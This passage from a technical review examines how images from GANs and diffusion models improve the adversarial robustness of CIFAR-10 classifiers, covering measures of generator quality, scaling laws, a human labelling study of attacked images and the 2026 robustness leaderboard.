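| StyleGAN2, a later GAN | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Even the Gaussian samples, which are extremely blurry, improved robustness slightly when 80% of each batch was real. Ranking the generative models by FID roughly matches ranking them by the robustness of the classifiers they helped train, but StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM and produced a less robust classifier.

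Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised the training set and that DDPM covered the range of real images better. Their measurements support this only weakly. The nearest neighbours of the DDPM images included 49.10% of a sample of test images, compared with 48.29% for StyleGAN2, which is a very small difference to explain a 2.6-point gap in robustness.

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, also found that FID did not predict which generator would help most, and proposed another measure. They start from the average distance between an image and the nearest one that a classifier $h$ mislabels, $\mathrm{Rob}(h)$, and prove that

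$$\left|\mathrm{Rob}_{\text{real}}(h)-\mathrm{Rob}_{\text{generated}}(h)\right|\le W,$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images of the same class, averaged over the classes. To see why, pair each generated image with a real one from its class. If the two are a distance $d$ apart, their distances to the nearest mislabelled image can differ by at most $d$. Averaging over the best pairing gives the bound.

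Because $W$ is hard to compute, they train a discriminator to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker changes both by up to $\epsilon$. If $A(\epsilon)$ is the best accuracy a discriminator can achieve, their measure is

$$\mathrm{ARC}=\int_0^\infty\left(A(\epsilon)-\tfrac12\right)d\epsilon .$$

Suppose all real images were identical, and all generated images were identical to one another but a distance $d$ from the real ones. The discriminator would classify every image correctly until the attacker could move each kind of image halfway to the other, at $\epsilon=d/2$, so ARC would be $d/4$. The measure requires an attacker because, without one, even a small network could identify nearly all the generated images, whichever model had produced them.

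Sehwag and colleagues report that, in their experiments, ARC correctly ranked the generators by the robustness they provided. Their theory does not guarantee this. They prove that $W$ is at least four times ARC, so a small ARC does not ensure a small $W$. Like FID, ARC does not use the labels.

### Better diffusion models and more images

Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model, and gave it the class as an input. This lowered FID on CIFAR-10 from about 3.2 to 1.82. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained a classifier with one million DDPM images and reached 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy. A network of the same size, trained for equally long with one million of Wang and colleagues' images, reached 91.43% and 63.96%, although their filtering and class labels may account for part of the gain.

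They also varied the number of generated images while keeping the length of training fixed.

| Generated images | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

About 500,000 generated images were enough to stop robustness from falling late in training. Going from one million to 50 million images raised robust accuracy by only about one percentage point, partly because the training run was too short to use most of the 50 million. With 20 million images, training six times as long raised robust accuracy from about 64% to 67.3%. The best robust accuracy, 70.69%, came from a long training run of a larger network on 50 million images.

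### Why realism helps a classifier in training

Wang and colleagues generated sets of one million images, varying the number of sampling steps between sets. They also compared a generator that took the class as an input with one that did not, whose images needed labelling afterwards.

| Generator | Sampling steps | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With class input | 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
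| With class input | 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| With class input | 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Without class input | 5 | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| Without class input | 10 | 2.64 | 89.40% | 61.92% |
| Without class input | 20 | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

For each generator, a lower FID led to a more robust classifier, although FID had not predicted which diffusion purifier was more robust. Unlike a purifier, a generator of training images receives no input from the attacker and has no particular original to preserve. Its images help the classifier if they are correctly labelled and, as a whole, resemble real photographs, which is roughly what FID measures.

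Giving the generator class labels can improve a classifier's accuracy even when the images are slightly less realistic. Images generated with labels in ten steps had a worse FID than images generated without them in 20 steps (2.48 against 1.96), but training on them gave 1.2 points more clean accuracy and 0.36 points more robust accuracy. The robust gain is small, but it exceeds the variation between repeated training runs, which was about 0.12 points. Large differences in realism matter much more. Images with an FID above 35 reduced robust accuracy by about five points, with or without class labels.

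Another possibility, still a conjecture, is that difficult images help more than realistic ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that some generated images are hard to classify robustly and that this benefits the network. As they added images, accuracy fell on the training set and rose on the test set, but the same pattern would appear if the network memorised less because it saw each image less often. Their filter also favours images that an ordinary classifier scores highly, and Sehwag and colleagues improved their results by selecting generated images close to real ones, so neither method favours difficult images.

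### How robustness grows with compute, data and realism

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained over 200 combinations of network and dataset on CIFAR-10 images from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. The networks had 6 to 316 million parameters, and the training sets contained 5 to 100 million images, nearly all of which a network saw only once. For a network with $N$ parameters and $D$ training images, they fitted the loss with

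$$L=\frac{A}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16},$$

where $A=6.69$ and $B=9.89$. The loss combines errors on clean and attacked images. A larger network reduces the first term and more data the second, but only a more realistic generator reduces the last.

They also found that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was close to $1.26-0.75L$. Together, the two formulas give the accuracy that an unlimited network with unlimited data would approach. This limit is about 76% for images with an FID of 6.8, 84% for the best generator they used, and 90% for a perfect one.

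A training run takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ operations, where $N$ is the size of the network and $D$ is the size of the dataset. The constant is large partly because each training step includes a ten-step attack. Under this formula, the best use of a given amount of compute is to increase the network and the dataset at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more images and reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

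Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on real images mixed with 500 million generated ones, 300 million of them distinct. It reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. By the formula for compute, it needed about seven times as much compute as the 71.59% network and gained about two points of robust accuracy. Another of their networks trained only on generated images and reached 71.7% robust accuracy, although its generators had learned from the real training set.

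Bartoldson and colleagues predict that matching human accuracy, which they put at about 90%, would need roughly $10^{30}$ operations even with perfect generated data. That would take 25,000 current graphics processors about 3,000 years. They therefore conclude that progress requires better training methods and architectures.

The exact ceiling is much less certain than the slow progress towards it. The study's best network is more than 15 points below the predicted ceiling of 90%, so the prediction extrapolates a long way. A second formula fitted the data about as well and implies a ceiling of about 87%. With a generator of current quality and $10^{25}$ operations, about 7,000 times the compute of the best network, the two formulas give about 80% and 79%, while a simple power law with no ceiling gives 88%.

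### Attacks that change what people see

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacks changed the class of the picture. To test this, three team members and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were counted as invalid.

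In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. One attacked horse, for example, looks like a dog. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object. The attack changed no pixel value by more than 8/255, but in 32 × 32 pixel images this was enough to alter or hide the subject. Such images may be more common when the target is a robust network, because an attack then has to change features that people also use.

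If people labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The benchmark therefore understates how close the network is to human performance, though a considerable gap remains.

The 90.46% figure is close to the predicted ceiling, but the match may be partly due to chance. The human study was small, and its participants were not independent of the research. Participants were about 25 points more accurate on the clean versions of the 2,629 images but still got roughly a tenth of them wrong, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

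Attacks can also make images ambiguous during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked partly like a dog after the weaker attack used in adversarial training. The network would learn to call this ambiguous image a horse, and extra generated images would not correct the mistake.

### The leading classifiers in 2026

The table shows how the CIFAR-10 record has risen under l-infinity attacks with a limit of 8/255.

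| Network | Generated images | FID of the generator | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without extra data, 2020 | None | – | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 3.15 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 1.82 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 1.65 to 1.82 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks also differ in size and length of training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the generated images. These networks were trained against l-infinity attacks, and Wang and colleagues' network is weaker against other kinds of attack, as is usual with such training.

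In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network still led the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench. All of the top ten entries were trained on generated images or built on a network that was, and none was newer than 2024. The runner-up, MeanSparse, adds a processing step to the leading network. It scored 75.28% under standard AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack that approximated the gradient of the added step. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, Wang and colleagues' 2023 network, trained on 50 million generated images, was still first with 42.66% robust accuracy.

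The evidence is weaker for full-size photographs. When Gowal and colleagues added five million generated images to ImageNet training, robust accuracy rose only from 44.44% to 45.30%. ImageNet has many more real images than CIFAR-10, so generated ones may help less.

The internal features of diffusion models can also help adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to align its features with those of a diffusion model, in addition to its usual task. The paper finds that the diffusion features are partly robust and reports consistent gains across several datasets and training settings.
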